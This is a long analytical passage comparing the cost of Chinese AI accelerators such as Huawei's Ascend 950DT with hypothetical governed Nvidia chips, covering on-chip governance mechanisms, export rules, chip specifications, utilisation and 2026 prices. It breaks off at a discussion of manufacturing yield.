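# Cost per effective FLOP of Chinese accelerators compared with governed imported AI chips

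## Governed chips, domestic chips and the question the comparison answers

AI accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. A company in China can buy them from abroad, chiefly from the American firm Nvidia, or from Chinese designers such as Huawei, which makes the Ascend line. Since 2022 the US government has restricted which foreign accelerators may reach China. As a middle course between unrestricted sales and a ban, some policy researchers have proposed selling chips with built-in mechanisms that restrict or report their use. An imported chip of this kind is a governed chip.

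A buyer in China who has a governed chip, or could buy one, and wants computing without usage limits broadly has two options. The buyer can tamper with the chip, which means defeating its protections, or buy domestic accelerators, which Chinese firms design and sell at home without foreign usage limits, even if some of the parts inside are foreign. The cost of the domestic option can be estimated from published figures, and a buyer who cares about money should not spend more on tampering than it saves compared with that option. The cost of computing on a Huawei chip therefore affects how hard a governed chip must be to break into.

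### What makes a chip governed

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms" for secure physical mechanisms in a chip or its associated hardware. One of its two main examples is the operating licence. A security module on the chip checks for a valid licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator must renew periodically, and stops the chip from running if the key has expired. Proprietary software has worked this way for decades, and some commercial hardware already does.

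*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes firmware (the low-level code on a device's own components) that would need a new licence from time to time to keep the accelerator running. The authority could withhold the next licence until auditors had evidence that recent use followed the agreed rules. The licence would then limit how the owner uses the chip as well as who may own it.

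Location verification, by contrast, only reports where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres of fibre away. Using several servers narrows the area. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That should be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. The method also can't show who is using the chip over a network.

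Either limit is only as strong as the chip's protections against tampering. Tamper resistance is the general term for how hard those protections are to defeat, and two designs increase it in different ways. A tamper-evident chip keeps a permanent mark of any attempt, which an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive chip detects the attempt and permanently disables itself before the attacker succeeds.

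Which design is needed depends on the kind of attacker. CNAS separates minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence deters covert adversaries, who lose something if they are caught, but that only disabling the chip works against overt adversaries, who do not care about being caught. If no foreign inspector ever visits a Chinese buyer's data centre, a broken seal has no consequences for the buyer. A disabled chip is a loss whether or not anyone inspects. If one attempt in three disables the chip, the buyer pays for three chips for every two it unlocks.

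CNAS found that leading firms already ship much of the functionality that governed chips need, but that the commercial versions are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close this gap.

### When a chip is secure enough

No protection against physical attack is absolute, and Petrie and Aarne treat resistance to it as a matter of deterrence. By that standard, protection suffices if circumventing it would cost most actors more than they would gain. There are exceptions, such as an intelligence service that wants a dozen unlocked chips for a special purpose and may pay almost anything for them. The standard is meant for buyers who want computing in bulk, for whom the cost per chip determines whether circumvention is worthwhile.

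The buyer's gain from unlocking a chip is harder to measure, because it depends on what other computing the buyer could get. The value of what the buyer does with the unlocked chip overstates the gain, often by a lot. Suppose that unrestricted computing from one chip is worth 100 to a laboratory, in any currency, and that the governed chip costs 30. If the laboratory has no other source of computing, it gains 70 by unlocking the chip, less the cost of unlocking it. If domestic accelerators that do the same work sell for 50, unlocking saves the laboratory only 20, before that cost. A lock that costs 40 to defeat is therefore worth defeating in the first case but not in the second.

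Whether a given protection is "secure enough" therefore depends partly on the Chinese chip market, because nobody can judge it without knowing the buyer's next-best option and its price.

Under the decision rule, the buyer tampers if buying and unlocking a governed chip costs less than buying the domestic accelerators that would do the same useful work, and otherwise buys domestic. A later section turns this rule into a formula for the break-even tampering cost. The unit of useful work is the effective FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. Effective FLOPs are the operations a chip actually completes for a given workload, as opposed to the peak on its data sheet.

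A buyer who already owns the governed chip has spent the purchase price whether or not they tamper with it. By tampering, they give up the chip's remaining value as a governed chip, meaning the permitted work it could still do or its resale price. If that value has fallen far below the purchase price, perhaps because the operating licence has lapsed, the owner has more reason to tamper than a new buyer, and the protection has to be stronger to deter them.

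The rule depends on domestic accelerators being available in the quantity needed and able to run the buyer's workload. It also depends on the buyer being willing to accept a governed chip, which is not certain in China.

### The parts of an AI chip and the numbers it works in

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one assembly. The logic die does the arithmetic. A factory prints many such dies on a round wafer and cuts them apart. Next to the logic die is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of thin memory dies that hold the model's numbers and feed them to the processor. An accelerator with too little HBM, or with slow HBM, is idle much of the time. The package is the base and fine wiring that join logic and memory and connect both to the circuit board. Nvidia's Blackwell and Huawei's Ascend 910C each put two logic dies in one package, so "one chip" is a fairly imprecise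 unit.

Any of these parts can be scarce, so the cost of a domestic accelerator depends on more than its logic die. The placement of a governing component among these parts also affects how hard it is to tamper with. Petrie and Aarne judge that a component on the main die would be the hardest to interfere with, since its signals never leave the silicon, but a manufacturer would probably need years to add one to each type of accelerator. A component retrofitted to a finished chip could be ready sooner but may be easier to detach.

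Accelerators do their arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. Each has a sign, some digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. FP16 uses 16 bits for each number, which allows 65,536 distinct patterns. FP8 uses 8 bits, which allows 256, and FP4 uses 4, which allows only 16. Engineers who use FP4 therefore give each small block of numbers a shared scale factor to make up for some of the lost range.

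Halving the number of bits per value typically doubles a chip's peak rate, and it halves the memory a model takes up. Before any scale factors, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes in FP16 and 50 in FP4. A chip gets the speedup only if it has circuits for the format. Nvidia's Hopper generation has them for FP8 but not for FP4, which Nvidia added with Blackwell. A claim that one accelerator has half the performance of another therefore means little unless it specifies the number format.

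### What Nvidia may sell to China, and on what terms

The legal position has changed several times in 2026. It centres on the H200, a Hopper chip one generation behind Blackwell. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that, as of early December, the US government still allowed H200 sales to China case by case. This arrangement does not cover Blackwell. The chips travel through the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff on them, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026).

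China also requires import licences for the H200. In July, a senior US Commerce Department official told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. US licences allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland, according to James (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

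Sales then grew quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), but on 17 November it told analysts that it was no longer shipping them. A US licence for an H200 remains possible in principle, but the chip's only maker has left the Chinese market.

Renting chips abroad has also become harder. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November requires a US licence for overseas data centres that supply Chinese-headquartered firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If the rule uses the existing export-control scale, on which an H200 scores a little under 16,000 points, the threshold is around 760 H200s.

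None of these terms makes the H200 a governed chip, because licences, quotas and tariffs bind the companies involved and are not mechanisms in the hardware. The nearest thing to such a mechanism is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, software that lets an operator prove the identity and location of its chips. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), the Nvidia chief executive's written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, presents it as a way to help detect and prevent smuggling. The software monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia plans to require neoclouds (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use it, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia has given no start date.

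Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation, in which the chip produces a cryptographically signed report about itself. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports this only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin. Washington does not license either of these for China, so the chip it will license there lacks the reporting feature.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may change part of this within weeks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by location or through inventory checks, according to Faisal's report on the Blackwell ban. The Act is not yet law, but on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Congress has passed a defence bill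 every year for more than half a century, so the Act seems likely to pass. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that they could implement the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

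Even so, the Act would not by itself produce the governed chip in the buyer's dilemma. The draft allows facility inspections or company attestations instead of location signals from the chip, and neither requires a hardware mechanism. The Act targets diversion, such as a chip exported to Malaysia that ends up in Shenzhen. A location check could expose that diversion, but it would not disable the smuggled chip or limit how a lawful owner in China uses a lawfully sold one.

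### Which parts are hypothetical

The governed half of the comparison is therefore largely hypothetical. No one now sells an accelerator in China whose hardware enforces foreign limits on its use. The price and tamper resistance of such a chip are unknown, as is the real cost of defeating that resistance. Petrie and Aarne offer a rough guess at how much extra cost AI developers would tolerate: 1–2% in typical cases, 5% where regulation demands it, and perhaps 20% with high-level political backing. If the chip needed new silicon, it would not arrive soon. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with integrated governing hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work.

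Huawei and its domestic rivals already sell accelerators, and outsiders can estimate their cost and performance with varying confidence. The governed chip is hypothetical, but an H200 or a Blackwell with an imagined lock can stand in for it, because Nvidia's existing chips have known specifications and reported prices. The comparison solves for the strength of that lock, so it need not be guessed in advance.

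## Choosing a measure of useful computing

To price the domestic option, a buyer has to know how many domestic accelerators would replace one governed chip. For the same pair of chips, that number can be two or nearly nine depending on how the buyer measures useful computing, so the buyer has to choose a measure before comparing prices.

The definition is simple:

effective FLOP/s = peak FLOP/s × utilisation

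A chip's peak is the rate it would reach if all its arithmetic circuits were always busy. Utilisation is the share of that rate a real workload achieves. A chip with a peak of 1 PFLOP/s and 40% utilisation does as much useful work as one with a peak of 0.8 PFLOP/s and 50% utilisation.

Software has a large effect on utilisation, so a later section deals with measured values. But part of utilisation depends only on the hardware, because slow memory leaves a chip idle. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor. A job that needs F operations and moves B bytes takes at least F ÷ peak seconds for the arithmetic and at least B ÷ bandwidth seconds for the data. The longer of these two times limits how fast the job can run. If moving the data takes longer, a higher peak does not speed up the job.

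Dividing a chip's peak computing rate by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform per byte read to stay fully busy. Huawei announced its Ascend 950DT with an FP8 peak of 1 PFLOP/s and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second (TB/s), so it needs 250 operations per byte. Some AI workloads require far more than that, and some require about two.

### Prefill, decode and training

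A language model answers a request in two stages. In prefill it processes the whole prompt at once. In decode it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

A model with 100 billion parameters stored in FP8 takes up 100 gigabytes. If it uses all its parameters for every token, each token requires about 200 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The Ascend 950PR has the same announced peak as the 950DT but less bandwidth, at 1.6 TB/s.

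Processing a 10,000-token prompt takes 2 × 10^15 operations, or two seconds on either chip at full speed. Reading the model from memory once takes 0.025 seconds on the 950DT and about 0.06 seconds on the 950PR, so the 950PR's slower memory hardly matters for this task.

During decode, memory bandwidth is the limit instead. For a single user, the chip has to read all 100 gigabytes again for every new token. That takes the 950DT 25 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.2, so utilisation is 0.8%. The 950DT can produce at most 40 tokens a second and the 950PR at most 16, even though their peak compute is identical.

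Operators raise utilisation by serving many users together, since one pass through the model can produce a token for each of them. With 125 users, the 950DT would spend as long on arithmetic as on reading the model, but memory usually runs out first. The chip also has to hold and reread a KV cache, a store of intermediate results, for each conversation. A 950DT with 144 gigabytes of memory has 44 left after loading the model. If each cache takes one gigabyte, 44 users fit, each step takes 36 milliseconds of reading and 8.8 of arithmetic, and utilisation reaches about 24%. Longer conversations need larger caches, so fewer users fit and utilisation falls.

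Huawei built its product line around this difference. Its rotating chairman, Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, presented the 950PR as the chip for prefill and for recommendation systems, and the 950DT as the chip for decode and training. (The 950PR's slower memory probably also reflects a shortage of HBM, which a later section takes up.)

Xu grouped training with decode because it needs fast memory and fast links between chips, although, like prefill, it processes many tokens at once and so does a lot of arithmetic per byte. Blablová and Rahman (2025) point out in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that some training steps, such as updating the model's parameters after each batch of data, involve little arithmetic and a lot of reading and writing. Large training runs also use thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, and a chip completes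 no operations while it waits for results from others. McGuire (2025) similarly writes in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* that training needs both high processing power and high bandwidth, while bandwidth is often more important for inference (running a finished model).

Developers tend to train at higher precision than they use for inference, so a chip's peak FP4 throughput, usually the highest throughput figure in its specification, is a poor guide to its value for training.

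### Published specifications

The table gives peak dense rates in PFLOP/s. "Dense" means the chip performs every multiplication. "None" means the chip has no circuits for the format, a dash means no usable figure is available, and ≈ marks a value inferred from other figures.

| Chip | Date of figures | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | July 2025 | 0.38 | none | none | 64 | 1.6 |
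| Huawei Ascend 910C | July 2025 | 0.75 | none | none | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR, as announced | September 2025 | – | 1.0 | 2.0 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR, on the Atlas 350 card | early 2026 | ≈0.43 | ≈0.80 | 1.56 | 112 | 1.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, as announced | September 2025 | – | 1.0 | 2.0 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, in the Atlas 650E server | 2026 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 96 | 4.0 |
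| Cambricon 590 | December 2025 | ≈0.25 | – | – | – | – |
| Cambricon 690 | August 2026 | over 0.70 | – | – | 196 | – |
| Biren BR100 | July 2025 | 1.02 | – | – | 64 | 1.6 |
| Nvidia H20 | early 2026 | ≈0.15 | ≈0.30 | none | ≈96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | December 2025 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | July 2025 (FP4: 2026) | 2.5 | ≈5.0 | 13.5 | 288 | 8.0 |

The figures for the 910B, 910C and BR100 come mainly from Blablová and Rahman, as do the B300's FP16 rate and memory. The exception is the 910B's memory, which they list as 32 gigabytes. The research organisation Epoch AI has since used 64, which fits better because it is half the 910C's 128. The 910C remains relevant despite its age. Huawei said in September that more than 1,000 of its large 910C systems were in use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*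 (2026). The BR100 has the highest FP16 peak of any Chinese chip in the table, but buyers can't treat it as an alternative. Biren never made it in large numbers because export restrictions cut off its supply of wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

The performance of chips from Cambricon, Huawei's main domestic rival, is harder to establish. McGuire puts the 590 at 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip. The A100's FP16 peak is 0.312 PFLOP/s, which implies about 0.25 PFLOP/s for the 590. The 690's figures come from a stockbroker's note cited in 华尔街见闻's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026). The broker wrote that mass production had begun early in 2026, but Reuters still described the chip as unreleased in September. Neither chip has a published bandwidth figure, so outsiders can't tell how well either would handle decode.

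Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic rates as the H100, the first Hopper chip, but faster and larger memory. The H20, a cut-down version that Nvidia made for China, lost most of its arithmetic speed but kept its memory bandwidth. McGuire is therefore right that the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, even though it has only 1.2 times the bandwidth. The B300's FP8 rate in the table is calculated by doubling its FP16 rate, since chips usually run FP8 twice as fast as FP16.

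This table will soon be out of date. Huawei now plans to release its next chip for decode and training, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That would be more than a B300 has.

### Common errors in reading specifications

**Announced and shipped performance.** Huawei announced the 950PR at 2 PFLOP/s in FP4, but the Atlas 350, the first card it sold with the chip, delivers 1.56 PFLOP/s and has an eighth less memory and bandwidth than announced, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator with 1.56 PFLOPS of FP4* (2026). The 950DT falls short by the same amount in Huawei's Atlas 650E server, which holds eight of the chips and is listed at 12.48 PFLOP/s, or 1.56 each. The matching figures suggest that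 Huawei uses the same reduced grade of processor in both products, and the Atlas 350's FP8 and FP16 rates are inferred on that basis. The reduction doesn't apply to every 950DT, since Huawei lists up to 1,000 PFLOP/s in FP8 for a system of 1,024 chips, which is close to the announced rate. Buyers therefore have to check the specification of the exact product on offer.

The Atlas 650E server's specification gives the arithmetic rate for all eight 950DT chips combined, but the bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s is for a single chip. Dividing both figures by eight would understate the 950DT's bandwidth by a factor of eight and make the chip look much slower at decode than it is.

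**Sparse and dense rates.** Many recent accelerators can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros in a model follow a fixed pattern, and their makers often advertise the resulting "sparse" peak, which is typically double the dense one. AMD lists its MI350X at 2.3 PFLOP/s dense and 4.6 PFLOP/s sparse in FP16. Few buyers can count on the higher rate, because a developer has to prune the model to fit the pattern. Comparing a sparse Nvidia figure with a dense Ascend figure makes the Ascend look about half as fast, relative to the Nvidia chip, as it is.

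A chip count can refer to dies or to packages. The 910C combines two 910B chips in one package, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025), and has double the 910B's arithmetic rate, memory and bandwidth. Mistaking a count of dies for a count of finished 910Cs therefore doubles the estimate of Huawei's output. Nvidia has used both counts for its coming Rubin rack, which it announced as the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed the NVL72, counting packages. Xu's keynote claimed that a Huawei system of 8,192 chips had 56.8 times as many processors as the NVL144. This understated Huawei's advantage in processor count, because each of its chips also contains two compute dies and a like-for-like count gives 114 times as many.

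Huawei has claimed that the Atlas 350 is 2.87 times as fast as the H20, and the press reported this next to the Atlas 350's FP4 rate. Tom's Hardware objected that the claim can't be verified, since the H20 has no FP4 circuits. The ratio matches the two chips' FP16 rates, 0.425 and 0.148 PFLOP/s, so it is probably an FP16 comparison.

### The H100-equivalent

Analysts who want to add up unlike chips need a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's dense FP8 rate divided by the H100's 1,979 TFLOP/s. The 910C has no FP8 circuits, so Epoch AI divides its FP16 rate by the H100's FP16 rate of 989 TFLOP/s instead. The two Ascends then come out as follows:

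- Ascend 910C: 752 ÷ 989 = 0.76
- Ascend 950DT, as announced: 1,000 ÷ 1,979 = 0.51
- Ascend 950DT, in the Atlas 650E: 804 ÷ 1,979 = 0.41

Huawei's new chip scores a third lower than its old one by this measure. McGuire found the same decline on the scale that US export controls use, and suggested that Chinese factories may be struggling to make advanced chips. The decline reflects a real reduction in hardware, since Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres each to two of about 400.

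Still, the ranking depends on the format. A developer who works in FP16 gets more from a 910C than from the announced 950DT. In FP8, the 950DT is rated at 1.0 PFLOP/s, while the 910C reaches at most 0.75 because it has to do the work on its FP16 circuits. The 910C therefore provides at most 0.38 of the H100's FP8 rate. Epoch AI's rule gives it twice that value because the rule compares each chip with the H100 in a format the chip supports, whether or not the buyer would use that format.

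The unit also doesn't account for memory. An H200 counts as 1.0, although it has nearly 50% more memory bandwidth than an H100, which is the main reason to buy one. An H20 counts as only 0.15, yet it would beat an H100 at decode for a single user. Epoch AI itself cautions that the measure leaves out memory, networking and software.

The H100-equivalent is still a reasonable unit for national totals. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.59 each. Its estimate for Nvidia is 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100-equivalents, or 3.9 each. But even for totals, the size of Nvidia's lead depends on the unit. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia's lead in 2026 would be nearly 200-fold in arithmetic but 71-fold in bandwidth.

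### How many domestic chips replace one governed chip

The choice of measure affects the buyer's decision more directly. The next table shows how many 950DTs it takes to match one B300 or one H200, the two stand-ins for a governed chip, on each measure.

| Measure | B300, in announced 950DTs | B300, in Atlas 650E 950DTs | H200, in announced 950DTs | H200, in Atlas 650E 950DTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
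| FP4 rate (H200 at its FP8 rate) | 6.75 | 8.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| FP8 rate | 5.0 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Memory capacity | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

According to Epoch AI, one B300 equals 6.75 950DTs in FP4 compute and 2.0 in memory bandwidth. Epoch AI suggests comparing the chips by bandwidth for workloads that depend on it. The ratio is lower in FP8 than in FP4 because Nvidia gave the B300 unusually strong FP4 circuits. The B300's FP4 rate is 2.7 times its FP8 rate, compared with twice for the 950DT.

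The effective FLOP already accounts for memory bandwidth. In the single-user decode example, a B300 would read the 100-gigabyte model in 12.5 milliseconds and produce 80 tokens a second, against the 950DT's 40. Both chips complete the same number of operations per token, so the B300's effective rate is twice the 950DT's, even though its FP8 peak is five times as high. The ratio of effective FLOPs equals the bandwidth ratio when bandwidth limits the work, and the peak ratio when arithmetic limits it and both chips reach the same utilisation. If Huawei's software keeps its chips less busy than Nvidia's does, the counts are too low.

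The H200 columns show that the gap between Chinese and American chips depends on which chips are compared and in what number format. If a model works well enough in FP4, a 950DT at its announced rate matches an H200, which is a Hopper chip and has to run the model in FP8. A lock therefore protects much less on an H200 than on a B300, counting only the computing that the buyer couldn't get from Huawei.

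Most buyers have a mixture of work, and they can weight the chip counts by the share of time the governed chip would spend on each kind. Suppose a B300 would spend half its time on prefill in FP4 and half on decode limited by bandwidth. At announced rates, replacing it would take 0.5 × 6.75 + 0.5 × 2, or about 4.4 chips. The 3.4 chips for prefill could be 950PRs, which have the same peak as 950DTs and cheaper memory, leaving one 950DT for decode.

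The buyer could split the work on the Nvidia side too. Epoch AI notes that the 950PR most resembles Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which also offers 2 PFLOP/s in FP4 and 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth. If a governed version of that chip were for sale, one 950PR would match it on both measures.

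## Reading prices and estimating manufacturing cost

Calculating the cost of a number of domestic chips requires a price per chip, and accelerators in China have several kinds of price. Huawei quotes a customer one price in July and a higher one in September. A university publishes the price at which it awarded a contract. A trader in Shenzhen asks as much as a smuggled server might sell for. An outsider can also estimate what a chip costs to make. The quoted price of Huawei's newest chip is nearly a hundred times the estimated cost of its processor silicon, so it matters a great deal which figure a buyer or government uses.

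### Huawei's prices in 2026

The most useful figures come from Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), which relied on three people familiar with the matter. By 10 September, Huawei had raised the indicated price of an Ascend 950DT card to above 250,000 yuan. Reuters converted 250,000 yuan to $37,255, a rate of 6.71 yuan to the dollar, which this section also uses for other yuan prices.

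Prices of older products rose too. A 950PR card sold for roughly 60,000 yuan ($8,900) at the start of the year and for more than 80,000 ($11,900) in September. A 910C board went from about 90,000 yuan ($13,400) to more than 110,000 ($16,400). Cambricon raised its indicated price for the 690 by 20–30% in two months, though the sources gave no exact figure. The sources blamed the cost of memory, which the next section covers.

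The 950PR's prices are firmer than the 950DT's. Reuters wrote that the 950PR "sold for" the lower price and "now fetches" the higher one, which suggests actual sales. The 950DT's price is a quote for a card that Huawei had promised only for the fourth quarter. The quote also depends on the customer. It rose by 20% to 50% over two months, depending on contract terms, so if every customer now faces about 250,000 yuan, the July quotes ranged from about 167,000 to 208,000 yuan ($25,000 to $31,000). A large buyer may well negotiate a price below the September figure, but "above 250,000" sets no upper limit.

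These prices all cover more than a bare chip. A card includes the processor, memory and other components, and the 910C price is for a board. That board presumably carries one 910C package, which contains two dies. If it carried two packages, the price per 910C would be half as high. The 950DT comes with either 96 or 144 gigabytes of memory, and Reuters did not specify which version the quote covers, so dividing the price by 144 may understate the price per gigabyte.

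TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) gives the same prices, but they come from Reuters, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia assumed a price of $20,000 for a 950DT, while acknowledging that no authoritative price existed. The September quote of $37,000 is nearly twice that, and even the lowest July quote implied by Reuters' percentages is about a quarter above Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI concluded that at $20,000 the 950DT matched a $40,000 B300 on memory bandwidth per dollar, but at $37,000 it offers only about half as much.

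### Lower and later figures

One published figure points the other way. The Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) estimates the order's value at $2.56 billion. That is $16,000 a chip, or about 107,000 yuan.

DeepSeek could plausibly get a discount on an order this large, but a discount of more than half during a shortage would be surprising. The total is a round number, which suggests that somebody multiplied the order size by an assumed unit price. If so, the total is not evidence of what DeepSeek will pay. At Reuters' price, the same order would cost about $6 billion.

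In November, ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reported that the first computing cluster built on the 950DT, a joint effort by Huawei and several other Chinese companies to serve customers abroad, cost 1 billion yuan. That would buy 4,000 cards at the September quote of 250,000 yuan each. The cluster must have fewer if Huawei charged anything close to that, because the total also has to cover servers, networking and a building. Project totals like this are a poor source of chip prices unless the other costs are known too.

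Calculations by the brokerage Bernstein, reported in 快科技's *CUDA护城河被华为+DeepSeek干掉一半* (4 December 2026), provide a better check. Using DeepSeek's data, Bernstein estimated that each Ascend 950 generates 118 yuan of revenue per hour when running one of DeepSeek's models. With 60% of capacity in use, it estimated that the cluster would have a gross margin of 80% and pay for itself in 11.4 months.

If the 60% still has to be applied to the hourly revenue, these numbers imply that the whole cluster, including the servers and the network, would cost about 470,000 yuan ($70,000) per card. Each card would bring in about 52,000 yuan in a month of about 730 hours. An 80% margin leaves about 41,000 yuan, and 11.4 months of that comes to 470,000. A card price of 250,000 yuan fits comfortably within this total. At 107,000 yuan, everything other than the card would have to cost more than three times as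 much as the card.

This only weakly supports the Reuters price, because the calculation depends on how Bernstein defined the margin, and 快科技 refers only to the "Ascend 950", which could mean the much cheaper 950PR. Still, nothing published since September suggests that the price of a 950DT has fallen back towards $20,000.

### What Nvidia's chips cost in China

The H200 has no current official price in China because Nvidia is out of that market. Epoch AI's figure of $40,000 for a B300 gives a rough ceiling for the licensed price. In an ordinary market, an H200 should not cost more than the B300, its much faster successor, so it should cost no more than $50,000 even if the buyer pays the full 25% tariff.

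Buyers in China have paid more. On 21 October, Northwestern Polytechnical University published the result of a tender for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan ($65,200) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). This is better evidence than a quote because a named buyer and a named supplier had agreed on the price, although the result does not confirm delivery or show where the cards came from. The university is on the US Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive controlled American goods, so it had few legitimate sources. It was also buying only two cards, and a company with a large order might pay less.

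Late in October, a seller in mainland China quoted about three times the previous year's price for a server with eight H200s. EconoTimes cautions that no sale has been confirmed.

The shortage behind these prices is partly due to policy. About 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong until Beijing allows large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies have received about 10,000 each. If Beijing released the stock, the mainland price would presumably fall quickly. Nvidia's accounts don't establish the official price either. Dividing its $2.4 billion of quarterly Hopper sales to China by 600,000 chips gives $4,000 each, which is far too low, so either most of the stock belongs to other sales or the 600,000 estimate is wrong.

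Prices for the B300 have risen much further. In June, TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求* (2026) reported that Chinese dealers had told the *Financial Times* that the price of a DGX B300, Nvidia's server with eight of the chips, had more than doubled in six months from 4 million yuan ($600,000). *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by late November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the US price. That is up to $425,000 per chip, including its share of the server.

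Sellers may not get that much. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s came up for sale after the US rule on remote access took effect in November. Some presumably came from data centres that had been serving Chinese customers. The rule also increases demand within China, because firms that can no longer rent chips abroad have to find them at home, so its net effect on prices is unclear. Bernstein used a lower markup for a different Blackwell product, putting the Chinese price of the GB200 at three times the American one.

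| Product | Date | Yuan | US dollars | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT card | September 2026 | over 250,000 | over 37,000 | Quote to customers |
| Ascend 950DT, DeepSeek order | September 2026 | about 107,000 | 16,000 | Outside estimate |
| Ascend 950PR card | September 2026 | over 80,000 | over 11,900 | Reported selling price |
| Ascend 910C board | September 2026 | over 110,000 | over 16,400 | Reported selling price |
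| Nvidia H200 card | October 2026 | 437,350 | 65,200 | Tender result |
| Nvidia B300, one eighth of a server | November 2026 | up to 2.9 million | up to 425,000 | Asking price |
| Nvidia B300 chip, outside China | 2026 | about 270,000 | 40,000 | Epoch AI's assumption |

A governed chip would probably sell for close to its American price plus any tariff, because its manufacturer would sell it legally and openly. For a B300 sold on the H200's terms, that would probably be about $40,000 to $50,000. The Chinese street price is the wrong proxy because smuggled B300s have no lock, and buyers pay extra for the smuggler's risk and the scarcity created by the export ban.

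Using $425,000 instead would make almost any domestic chip look cheap. In Bernstein's comparison, the Ascend cluster pays for itself seven months sooner than the GB200, but 快科技 notes that the GB200 would have the cost advantage without the markup in China.

### Yield and die size

Prices in a shortage reveal little about what a chip costs to make. An estimate of that cost starts with yield, the share of manufactured dies that work. Dust, faulty patterning and other accidents leave defects scattered across a wafer, and a single one can ruin the die it lands on. The simplest formula for yield is

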